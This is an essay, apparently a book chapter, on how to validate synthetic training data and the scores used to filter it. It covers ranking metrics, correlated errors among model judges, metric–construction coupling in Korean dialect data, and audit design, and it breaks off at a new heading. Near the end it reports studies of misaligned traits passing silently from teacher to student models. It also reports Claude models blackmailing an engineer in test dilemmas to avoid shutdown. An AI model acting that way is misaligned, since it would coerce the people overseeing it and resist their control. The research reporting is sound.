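A developer often has a few real inputs but no labels for them, such as questions that users have typed into a database search. Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SynQuE*, tested whether such inputs are enough to rank synthetic datasets. They compared several scores, of which these are the main ones:

- Proxy-A-Distance (PAD) trains a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from real ones. A dataset ranks higher if the classifier makes more mistakes.
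- MMD is the same measure that DAS uses, but with the real inputs as the reference.
- MAUVE compares two distributions of text and penalises both unrealistic text and missing kinds of text.
- Mean distance to medoid (MDM) groups the synthetic inputs into clusters and measures how spread out each cluster is. It doesn't use the real inputs.
- LENS uses language models to judge how easily the synthetic and real inputs can be told apart.

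For LENS, a reasoning model reads samples of real and synthetic inputs and lists up to ten similarities and ten differences. A second model uses these lists to rate how likely each input is to be real, and separately how likely it is to be synthetic. Chen and Zhong found that such ratings depend on which dataset the model sees first, which label the question mentions, and the model's bias toward certain ratings. They therefore collect ratings in both orders and for both labels, divide them by the average rating for a comparison set, and combine the results. A dataset ranks higher if the second model is less able to distinguish it from the real inputs.

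They tried these scores on four tasks. For each score, they took the three highest-ranked datasets and averaged the results of students trained on them:

| Task | All datasets | PAD | MMD | MAUVE | MDM | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial tweets | 49.6 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 52.0 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 37.8 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
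| Classifying images | 56.9 | 56.5 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 57.6 |
| Navigating websites | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 26.3 |

On the two simpler text tasks, choosing datasets by any of the scores gave better results than choosing at random. The gains of 2 to 6 points are worthwhile for a method that needs no labels or training runs. Spread within clusters was the best predictor for tweets, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across 32 datasets.

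The same measure was misleading for images, where its average rank correlation was about −0.3 and the datasets it ranked highest were worse than average. Many of the synthetic images were ambiguous, such as pictures of stages that could pass for throne rooms, and a set of ambiguous images can still be very varied. No score helped much in web navigation. Each website had only five synthetic datasets, so the best three could not differ greatly from the average of all five.

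Chen and Zhong recommend LENS for complex tasks and call it the only consistently useful score. Their results support this only weakly. LENS had the highest rank correlation in web navigation, but it was just 0.15, and choosing by MMD gave a slightly larger gain. In one of the three groups of image classes, the correlation for LENS was −0.28.

The number of real inputs made a large difference. On the database task, increasing it from 25 to 50 raised the average rank correlation from 0.23 to 0.67 for MAUVE and from 0.16 to 0.59 for PAD. For one database, MAUVE's correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.81. A developer with only 25 real inputs could therefore get a ranking that 25 more would reverse.

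Chen and Zhong also tried a form of perplexity on the database task. They trained a model on each synthetic dataset and measured its perplexity on the real inputs. This requires training runs that the other scores don't need. The average rank correlation with performance was −0.11, so this version of perplexity was not useful for predicting performance on that task.

Combining the scores seemed to work much better. Chen and Zhong tried more than 7,700 weighted combinations, and for one database the best had a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.65 for the best single score. But they chose the weights using the same datasets they reported results on, and two generators with four types of prompt would make only eight datasets. With eight results, five columns of random numbers would reach a Pearson correlation of about 0.85 on average if given the best possible weights. Chen and Zhong's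 weights could not be negative, which makes a high correlation by chance less likely, but the combination still needs testing on datasets that were not used to choose it.

A developer can use real inputs to check whether a synthetic dataset covers the questions people ask, but not whether its answers are right. If a dataset pairs realistic questions with database queries that return the wrong records, all these scores will be the same as if the queries were correct. The rankings may still have worked because the datasets had similar error rates, or because the generators that wrote more realistic questions also answered them better. Labelling a few dozen of the real questions and checking a sample of the synthetic answers would help a developer find out which.

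## What makes an outside standard independent of the data it checks?

Labelling real questions and checking synthetic answers both require an external standard. The standard can contain errors, as long as they are unrelated to the generator's. Suppose a generator answers 1,000 day-count questions and gets 100 wrong by subtracting the dates. Two checkers answer the same questions, each with 90% accuracy. One is a clerk with a calendar who makes mistakes at random. The other is a related model that gets the same 100 questions wrong by subtracting the dates.

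The clerk will disagree with most of the generator's 100 errors and about 90 of its 900 correct answers. The sister model's answers will all match the generator's, so it is useless as a check.

A standard that people call "ground truth" may not be independent of the data it checks. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, points out that some researchers use the term for the best available information about the world, and others for whatever labels people or programs have assigned. Under the second definition, labels that a model wrote can count as ground truth even if they have no connection to the world.

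The main kinds of standard fail in different ways:

| Standard | What it can certify | What it misses | How independence can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the question | The generator wrote the formal statement |
| Program tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Untested inputs and requirements | The generator wrote the tests |
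| Measured outcome | What happened in a particular case | Cases with no recorded outcome | The generator saw the outcome in training |
| Expert label | An informed person's judgement | Ambiguity and common misconceptions | The expert shares the generator's misconception or has seen its answer |
| Held-out real data | Performance on cases like those collected | Cases that the collection left out | The generator learned from the same collection |
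| Another model | That two models give the same answer | Errors the models have in common | The models learned from similar data or from each other |

### Checkers and measured outcomes

Mathematics and programming have the strongest standards, because a program can often check the answer. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, regardless of the generator's confidence in it. But it checks only the formal statement it receives. If the generator translates the clinic question as "find the difference between the two dates", a proof checker can correctly certify that the answer is seven. Someone still has to compare the translation with the original question.

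Program tests have the same weakness when the generator writes them, as GPT-4o did for the Verilog data. They also cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A day-counting program that ignores leap years will pass any set of tests without a leap year.

A measured outcome doesn't have to be translated into formal terms, but it may already be in the generator's training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known results. Some forecasts clustered near 0 and 1, which is consistent with the models' training data containing the answers to some questions. An outcome is a fair test of a forecast only if it could not have been in the model's training data.

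### When the data and the score use the same word list

The same topic tree shaped both Simula's data and the data's coverage score, and this coupling probably inflated the score. Han (2026) measured such an effect directly in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*.

Licences prevent researchers from redistributing the main collections of Korean dialect, so Han tested how well synthetic examples could replace them. Han trained copies of Qwen3.8-27B on real or synthetic examples and tested them on 1,000 items from five regions. The models had to translate dialect into standard Korean, identify a sentence's region, and translate standard sentences into a particular dialect.

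To make the synthetic data, Han extracted dialect markers (regional words and word endings) from the real training data. Rules then inserted these markers into standard Korean sentences that a language model had written. Han compared the resulting students with the untrained base model and with a student trained on real data:

recovery = (synthetic-data student − base model) / (real-data student − base model)

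A recovery of 0% means that the synthetic data brought no improvement, and 100% means that they worked as well as real data.

Han scored the dialect sentences by counting known markers in the output ("dialectness") and checking whether they belong to the right region ("region match"). Han also used chrF, which measures how many short character sequences the output shares with a human dialect version of the same sentence. With 26,600 synthetic examples, dialectness rose from 0.0337 to 0.1329, compared with 0.1412 for real data. The synthetic examples therefore recovered 92.3% of the gain from real data (0.0992/0.1075). They recovered 119.3% of the gain on region match but only 72.4% on chrF.

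Han found that the rules could insert every marker on the scoring list in all five regions. This explains the region-match figure more simply than the literal reading, that synthetic dialect taught the student better than real dialect did.

Han then split the markers before generating any data. The rules could use 80% of them, and the scorer counted only the other 20%. The table compares a student trained on this data with one trained on data from rules that could use all the markers. Each student trained on 8,600 examples, and the same withheld markers determined the first two scores for both.

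| Measure | Recovery, rules had all markers | Recovery, rules lacked the scored markers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Translating dialect into standard Korean | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Writing dialect, by chrF | 67.9% | 70.2% |

Withholding a fifth of the markers cut dialectness recovery by 84 percentage points, while the three measures that don't use the marker list rose slightly. These increases were no larger than the differences between two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds, so they are probably noise.

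The comparison with human sentences, at about 70%, is probably the best guide to general dialect ability, although chrF penalises valid alternative wordings. The 91.8% mostly reflects the student having learned the words on the list. The 8.1% reflects how rarely it produced words that its data did not teach, so it is no better than the 91.8% as an estimate of general ability.

The main comparison has one training run per side, and the two students shared only about two thirds of their source sentences. However, a second synthetic sample without the scored markers gave a dialectness recovery of 8.4%, close to the main run's 8.1%. About 2.8% of the main run's examples still contained word endings that the scorer would count, which would more likely raise the 8.1% than lower it. Han did not ask dialect speakers to judge the output.

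Han also defined a statistic for the overlap, metric–construction coverage:

MCC = |V_eval ∩ V_construct| / |V_eval|

V_eval is the set of forms that the scorer counts, and V_construct is the set that the rules can produce. An MCC of 1 means that the rules can produce everything the scorer rewards. Han kept the students' outputs fixed and rescored them with 200 different word lists at each level of overlap, all of the same size:

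| MCC | Median dialectness recovery | Middle 95% of lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −54.8% | −191.4% to 9.5% |
| 0.25 | −0.9% | −70.4% to 40.9% |
| 0.50 | 32.8% | −7.9% to 63.9% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% | 30.2% to 79.6% |
| 1 | 84.8% | 73.7% to 96.8% |

The same sentences could therefore look worse than the base model's or nearly as good as the real-data student's, depending on the list. The results also became much less precise as the overlap fell, because recovery divides by the gap between the real-data student and the base model, and that gap was a third as large with no overlap. Han suggests building a list from an outside source, such as a published dialect dictionary.

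Developers can calculate this statistic when they can list both sets, such as the topics or question templates used for generation and those used for scoring. Nobody can list a model's beliefs, so developers have to estimate the overlap between two models' beliefs from the errors the models make.

### Agreement with another model

Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026), in *WildSci*, relied on agreement between models to check 56,000 multiple-choice science questions. Qwen models had written the questions and answers from research papers. The researchers collected eight answers to each question from open-weight models and grouped the questions by how many of these matched the original label. They then had two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer 500 questions from each of two groups:

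| Earlier answers | Flash agrees with label | Pro agrees with label | Flash and Pro agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight match the label | 95.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| The majority match the label | 78.6% | 80.2% | 80.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the labels are good enough for training, but the 95% to 96% figures apply only to questions on which eight answers had already agreed. The lower figures for the other group could reflect wrong labels or Gemini's mistakes on harder questions. In that group, even when the two Gemini models gave the same answer, it contradicted the label 11% of the time.

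The student models' benchmark results don't settle the matter either, because they were not a sensitive test of the labels. Training a small Qwen model on the unanimous questions raised its average on three science benchmarks from 24.5% to 31.8%. The average was still 31.0% when the training data also included the majority group and a group where most answers contradicted the label.

What agreement implies about accuracy depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's errors. Let a be the share of labels that are right, c the chance that the checking model agrees with a right label, and s the chance that it agrees with a wrong one. Then

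agreement = a × c + (1 − a) × s

Since c cannot exceed 1, a must be at least (agreement − s)/(1 − s). For 96% agreement, this gives:

| Chance of agreeing with a wrong label | Lowest possible label accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.42 | 93% |
| 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 60% |

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, give a rough idea of s. They compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, versus 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. For 71 models on four-option questions, the figure was 60%, versus 33% for random picks.

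WildSci questions also have ten options. Even if Gemini answered every mislabeled question wrong and had a 42% chance of picking the same wrong option as the label, at least 93% of the labels would be right. An average amount of shared error therefore only slightly weakens the evidence from WildSci. But requiring eight answers to agree removes the mistakes that models make less consistently, so the wrong labels that remain are errors that models make more consistently than average.

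Other studies show how high s can be for such errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases where Jev, a model that grades answers against a rubric, was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three general language models matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the standard. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

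n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would almost never have happened. Using models from different families hardly helped, since the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, compared with about 0.44 within families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

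Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and each item has a fixed answer, it was worth 1.99 votes.

A stronger checker isn't necessarily a more independent one. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, is

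κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

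Some measurements of shared error overstate how much models have in common. Kim and colleagues' baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely, but two unrelated models might both choose the same plausible one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the errors of each pair of models, where error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Because both models' errors include the same outcome, they can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen and two models give unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

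The multiple-choice format can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small Llama model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters. This is a good reason to shuffle the options before using one model to check another, although whether two models give the same wrong answer is a separate question.

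The cause of a shared error often matters less to a developer than its frequency. A wrong label will pass whether the checker learned the same falsehood or chose the same wrong option because it looked plausible. Agreement with Gemini is therefore good evidence that WildSci's unanimous labels contain few isolated mistakes, but weak evidence about mistakes that many models make.

### Errors in human labels

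When several models contradict a dataset's label, the label itself may be wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement and divide its error into three parts:

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

β_j is the difficulty of item j, ρ_i is the lasting tendency of annotator i, and σ_ijt is the effect of circumstances on occasion t, such as tiredness. Adding annotators averages out the last two parts but leaves the first. If the clinic question leads most people to subtract the dates, a hundred annotators will produce a confident majority for "seven". A model trained on what people write may have learned the mistake from them.

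Chew and colleagues applied this framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators labelled each pair, explained their choices, and reviewed the labels and explanations two months later. The odds of a label differing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 11.2). For a typical annotator, that means an error rate of about 35% instead of 6%. The researchers used the same annotations to decide which items were ambiguous, so this estimate is partly circular.

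A label can differ from the consensus without being a mistake. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong only if its annotator later rejected it, errors were somewhat less likely on ambiguous items, and annotators often stood by a minority reading. Such items may have no single correct label, and a score that penalises every disagreement with the majority will penalise some defensible answers.

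People seem to provide more independent votes than models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three datasets. This comparison favours people because the sampled labels came from the same 100 annotators whose majority defined the right answer. Human labels also lose much of their independence if annotators see the generator's answer before giving their own.

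### Real data from the wrong population

Real examples with accurate labels can still be the wrong test. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, consider a developer whose data come from a source distribution P, but whose model will serve a target distribution Q. Synthetic data help if

L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base)

where L_Q is the expected error on the target, θ_aug is the model trained with synthetic data, and θ_base is the model trained without them. A validation set drawn from P estimates L_P instead.

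One of their examples is a hospital that adds synthetic patients to its training data, sees better results in internal tests, and then deploys the model in a clinic with different patients. The following invented figures show how the improvement could reverse:

| Patients | Share at hospital | Share at clinic | Error without synthetic data | Error with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 95% | 50% | 10% | 8% |
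| Rare group | 5% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| All hospital patients | | | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| All clinic patients | | | 15% | 19% |

The hospital's test correctly shows an improvement for its own patients. Testing more of them would only make the 9.1% figure more precise. The hospital might notice the harm if it examined the rare group separately, but only if its records included such patients.

This problem is common with synthetic data because developers often generate them when they lack data from the target. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency, since developers also need the missing data to find out whether the synthetic data worked. But a few hundred target cases may be enough for testing even when training would need thousands. Without even a small sample, developers can't reliably tell whether the synthetic data helped or did harm.

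### When every item looks right

An independent standard for individual items can still miss what a model learns from the whole dataset. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, the student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for a comparison model.

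Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Nature Asia, a site run by the journal's publisher, reports that students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. An expert could have checked every remaining sequence without finding any mention of owls or any threat, because the traits showed up only when the researchers tested the student's behaviour.

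The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model, so it matters most when a model trains on its own output. Using a student from a different family may offer some protection. Nature Asia notes that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits were simple.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so its explanation may not cover the original GPT-4.1 results. Even if it does, the risk would remain for the many developers who use LoRA.

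Testing the student model is not enough if the test closely resembles the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in a test made up of fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic generated thousands of similar dilemmas and used a model judge to keep only responses in which Claude did not take the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these examples reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%.

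Filtering by scores from the preference model that Anthropic used to rate responses in training worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, which generated the data, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

Responses that explained the ethical reasons for Claude's choice worked much better, cutting misbehaviour on the test to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations, so anyone who looked only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

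The researchers also tried a dataset in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. This data was much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of it produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on an audit of overall behaviour. Claude had written and revised this data, so model-written data can produce improvements that extend beyond a test resembling the training data. But the audits were also automated, and they could still make the same errors as Claude even though they were separate from the training cases.

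## What study would show that a score can be relied on?

Suppose a developer building a legal assistant for tenants has a model write 20,000 questions with answers. A related model rates each answer's correctness from 0 to 1, and the developer keeps the 15,000 rated 0.8 or higher. Some questions ask for the last day to respond to a notice. In this invented example, the law does not count the day of the notice, so a tenant who receives a 14-day notice on 3 March has until 17 March. The generator nearly always counts that day and answers 16 March, and the scorer makes the same mistake. Of the accepted answers, 300 (2%) are to deadline questions, and all 300 are wrong.

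The developer doesn't know any of this. A good validation study would reveal it and also show whether the filter is worth using for the other 98%.

### Stating the claim first

"The filter works" is too vague to test. The developer could mean any of these claims:

- Correctness: at least 95% of accepted answers are right, and at least 80% are right in every topic.
- Training utility: a student trained on high-scoring answers does at least two percentage points better on a tenancy-law exam than one trained on a random selection of the same size.
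- Coverage: the accepted set has at least 50 questions on each of 20 topics that tenancy lawyers consider important.

Each claim applies to a particular population, which here means one generator, one set of prompts, one country's law and one cut-off. The developer should write down the claim, the population and the result that would count as failure before seeing any labels. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to decide afterwards that a topic with bad results was never part of the claim.

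Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, took this precaution when they tested whether judge models favour text from their own model family. Before the analysis, they assigned 134 prompts to exploration and 66 to confirmation. They also set exclusion rules in advance and used them to drop a model that rated 88.5% of its comparisons as ties.

### Auditing accepted and rejected answers

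A random audit of 300 accepted answers will include about six deadline questions. If all the other answers are right, the lawyers will find about six errors, and in roughly 19 out of 20 audits they will find between two and 11. The developer will correctly estimate accuracy at about 98%, and the six errors will look like a small amount of random error.

If the developer instead draws 15 answers from each of the 20 topics, the audit is no larger, but all 15 deadline answers are wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among accepted deadline answers is then 78% to 100%, so the correctness claim fails.

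A stratified audit like this one needs weights to give an overall figure. The raw error rate is now 15 in 300, or 5%, because the audit includes far more deadline questions than their share of the data. The correct estimate is

overall accuracy = Σ (topic's share of accepted answers) × (accuracy in that topic)

which gives 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%, as before.

The number of answers per topic determines how small a problem the audit can detect:

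| Answers checked in a topic | Chance of finding an error if 5% are wrong | Chance if 20% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate if none are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 45% |
| 15 | 54% | 96% | 18% |
| 30 | 79% | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | nearly 100% | 5% |

The last column is a one-sided 95% limit. Fifteen answers without an error are just enough to support a claim of 80% accuracy in a topic. Supporting a claim of 95% accuracy would take 59 error-free answers per topic, or 1,180 in total.

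Stratifying by topic helps find a group of bad answers only if the group matches a topic. Deadline questions could make up a small part of each of the topics of evictions, deposits and rent increases. For every error, the lawyers should therefore write down the right answer and the apparent cause. If six answers all give a deadline one day early, that suggests a common cause, and the developer can then search the whole dataset for questions about dates and check another 15.

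The sample should include low-, medium- and high-scoring answers from each topic. If the wrong answers have the highest scores, raising the cut-off won't remove them.

The audit also needs to include rejected answers, because accuracy among accepted answers does not show how much the filter helped. Suppose 98% of the accepted answers are right. If 60% of the 5,000 rejected answers are also right, filtering raised accuracy from 88.5% to 98%. If 97% of the rejected answers are right, filtering raised accuracy only from 97.75% to 98% and discarded 4,850 right answers. The rejected answers to the deadline questions may include the few that say 17 March.

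The lawyers should not see the score or know whether the filter accepted an answer, and they should work out their own answer before reading the generator's. Two lawyers should label each item independently. Awuni and colleagues asked people to compare 400 pairs of model responses without knowing which models had written them, and the two annotators they retained agreed on only 266. Agreement should be higher on questions about deadlines, which have definite answers, but the lawyers need a way to mark questions that have no single right answer.

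### Planting the generator's own mistakes

An audit may find few errors of the kind that most worries the developer. A quicker test is to add errors to the data deliberately and see whether the score falls. *SynAE* tested its measure of validity this way on 225 conversations in which an assistant uses software tools to recommend tourist attractions. The researchers kept the users' requests but, in a chosen share of the conversations, replaced a tool input or the final recommendation with one that did not fit the request. A small judge model then decided whether the assistant in each conversation had done what the user asked. Each additional 10% of conversations altered in this way lowered the pass rate by about 10 percentage points.

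This shows that the judge detects such damage. Its verdicts on 100 synthetic conversations also matched people's fairly well, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61. But the planted errors contradicted the user's request, so the judge could find them by comparing two pieces of text. As with Simula's planted errors, the test gives little evidence about whether the judge would detect mistakes that it would make itself.

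For the tenancy filter, the developer could take 100 deadline questions whose answers lawyers have verified and prepare three versions of each: one with the right date, one with a wrong date chosen at random, and one with the date that results from counting the day of the notice. The same model should write the explanations for all three, so that differences in style don't affect the result. The acceptance rates might look like this (the figures are invented):

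| Answer | Accepted by the related scorer | Accepted by an unrelated scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Right date | 30% | 90% |
| Random wrong date | 4% | 5% |
| Date from the misconception | 92% | 12% |

If the developer planted only random mistakes, both scorers would seem excellent. The difference between the last two rows measures how much the scorer shares the misconception. It is 88 points for the related scorer and seven for the unrelated one. With 100 questions, each rate has a standard error of at most five points, so the test can easily detect a gap of 88 points but can't reliably detect one of seven.

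The test is only as good as its list of misconceptions. The list can include errors found in the audit and the generator's most common wrong answer when it answers a verified question many times. Law teachers could also add the mistakes that students usually make.

### Validating a score without human labels

In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) propose replacing human labels altogether with deliberately damaged texts. They start with texts that people consider correct and have a language model damage them at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good metric should give lower scores to more heavily damaged texts, so they rate each metric by the correlation between its scores and the damage levels.

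To test the method, they calculate two correlations for every metric, one with the damage levels and one with human judgements of real system outputs. They then measure how similarly the two sets of correlations rank the metrics:

meta-correlation = ρ(correlations with people, correlations with damage levels)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. On questions about Czech and Slovak regional knowledge, the best meta-correlation was 0.96. On summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model that did the damage and how they prompted it, and on translation from English to Czech it ranged from 0.28 to 0.49. It was above 0.9 in several tests on translation from Czech to Ukrainian, but partly because one family of metrics ignores Cyrillic letters and was easy to rank last.

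A high meta-correlation means the method can tell better metrics from worse ones. It does not show how many wrong answers a metric will let through, which is what a developer setting a filter needs to know. The method also depends on the original texts being right. If the developer used the generator's own answers as the originals, "16 March" would count as undamaged and "17 March" as an error.

Eigler and colleagues consider circularity a serious problem mainly when the same language model both damages the texts and serves as the metric. That view seems too narrow, since different models often share mistakes. Eigler and colleagues also say a new task may need a small set of human labels to check that the method works. For a legal filter, synthetic validation is a good way to discard weak scores before the lawyers start labeling, but it doesn't replace their labels.

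### Crossing generators with scorers

The planted-error test compares two scorers, which may differ in strictness as well as in which claims they accept as true. To isolate the effect of a scorer and generator sharing an origin, the developer needs several of each, with every scorer judging every generator's answers. A regression like the one in Jin and colleagues' odds-ratio study can then separate that effect from how lenient the scorers are and how plausible the generators' errors are. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, fits a similar regression and finds that judges are modestly lenient towards their own model families.

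It is easy to make the wrong comparison with such data. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families compare responses from every pair of families, for a total of 9,312 judgements. The table shows the average share of support that the responses received:

| Family | From its own judge | From the other judges | Difference | Own judge's support for other families | Naive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
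| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.486 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.486 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.501 | −0.004 |

Every judge rated Qwen's responses high and Yi's low. The naive difference, which compares a judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of the others, therefore makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge look fair. When the responses stay the same and only the judge changes, both judges give their own family a 7.6 percentage point advantage. The average across the four families was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

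The judges were also sensitive to order. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two responses, the verdict changed in 55.4% of cases. To keep this from distorting the comparison, they showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Any study that uses pairwise judgements should do the same.

In a crossed study, having many models matters more than having many judgements. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models wrote the model-written descriptions and made the choices. Żatuchin estimated that a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted from the text's general appeal and the model's general preference for model-written text. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6, so the study found no clear own-model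 effect.

Treating every choice as an independent observation would have made the effect look highly significant. On products and films, though, results for particular pairs of generator and chooser varied much more than chance in the individual choices could explain, and more choices from the same pairs do not remove that variation. The standard error of the own-model effect is

√( (σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1) )

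where k is the number of models, n is the number of judgements per pair, p is the typical share and σ is the extra variation between pairs. With Żatuchin's estimate of σ, five models with 3,000 judgements per pair would have an 85% chance of detecting an effect of five points. Eight models with only 200 per pair would have an 86% chance, with 12,800 judgements instead of 75,000.

A model that does not favour its own product descriptions may still accept its own errors. The descriptions in that experiment all drew on the same facts, so choosing between them did not test whether a model favours claims that match its own answers. Żatuchin also analysed an older experiment in which four models answered questions after reading a retrieved passage and a model-written one. The estimated effect there was much larger, at 14.8 points, but the interval was wide. A passage written by the reading model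 repeats the answer that model would already give, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the model's own text from a preference for its own answer. The developer of a data filter should directly measure how often the scorer accepts wrong answers, because that is the important outcome for a filter.

The developer should also estimate the effect separately for each scorer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference varied widely among ten judges. Once the analysis allowed for this variation, the average was not significant on any of the qualities they rated. An average near zero can hide a large bias in the scorer the developer uses.

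### Training students

If the claim is about training utility, the developer has to train student models. One design is to draw 5,000 answers each from the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the scores, and another 5,000 at random from the whole pool. The random set matters because a high-scoring set could beat a low-scoring one without being any better than unfiltered data. The sets should contain about the same number of answer tokens, because in Necula and colleagues' experiments, differences in length explained much of what one score seemed to predict.

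Each selection needs several training runs, each with a new random seed and a new draw of answers. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, three runs per selection give a 95% interval of about ±2.3 points on the difference between two selections. Five runs narrow it to ±1.5 and ten to ±0.9. Supporting a claim of a two-point advantage therefore takes at least five runs per selection, and more if the true advantage is not much above two points.

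The students should take an exam that neither the generator nor the scorer helped to write, along with a separate set of questions for every slice that looked suspicious in the audit. The results might look like this (again invented):

| Training selection | Tenancy-law exam | 200 deadline questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62% | 20% |
| Lowest third of scores | 58% | 45% |
| Middle third | 61% | 22% |
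| Highest third | 65% | 4% |

Students trained on high-scoring answers do better on the exam, but they also learn wrong deadlines. This barely affects their results because the exam has few deadline questions. A fifth group of students could train on the same answers with the deadlines corrected. Comparing this group with the students trained on the uncorrected answers would show how much harm the errors do.

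When real test questions are scarce, a developer may want the generator to write the test too. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, combine a few real labelled examples with many synthetic ones to bound a model's error on real data. The bounds tighten only as the synthetic distribution gets closer to the real one. If the generator wrote the test in the tenancy example, its answer key would give the wrong date, 16 March, and a student model that had learned the mistake would get full marks.

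### Correcting an average with a few labels

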